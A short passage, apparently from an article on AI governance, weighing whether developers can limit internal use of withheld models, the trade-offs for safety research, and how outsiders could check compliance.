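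Developers could also limit their own use of a model they withhold, as Anthropic does on a small scale with its 14-day wait. Deciding which research to limit would be difficult, because the same experiment can improve both a model's abilities and its safety. A stricter limit would keep the model from researchers who could use it to find flaws or build safeguards. To check compliance, outsiders would also need records of how employees use the model, which are among a company's most sensitive records. These limits would matter even more if the leading companies kept the strongest models internal for good, as some of Mills's sources favour.
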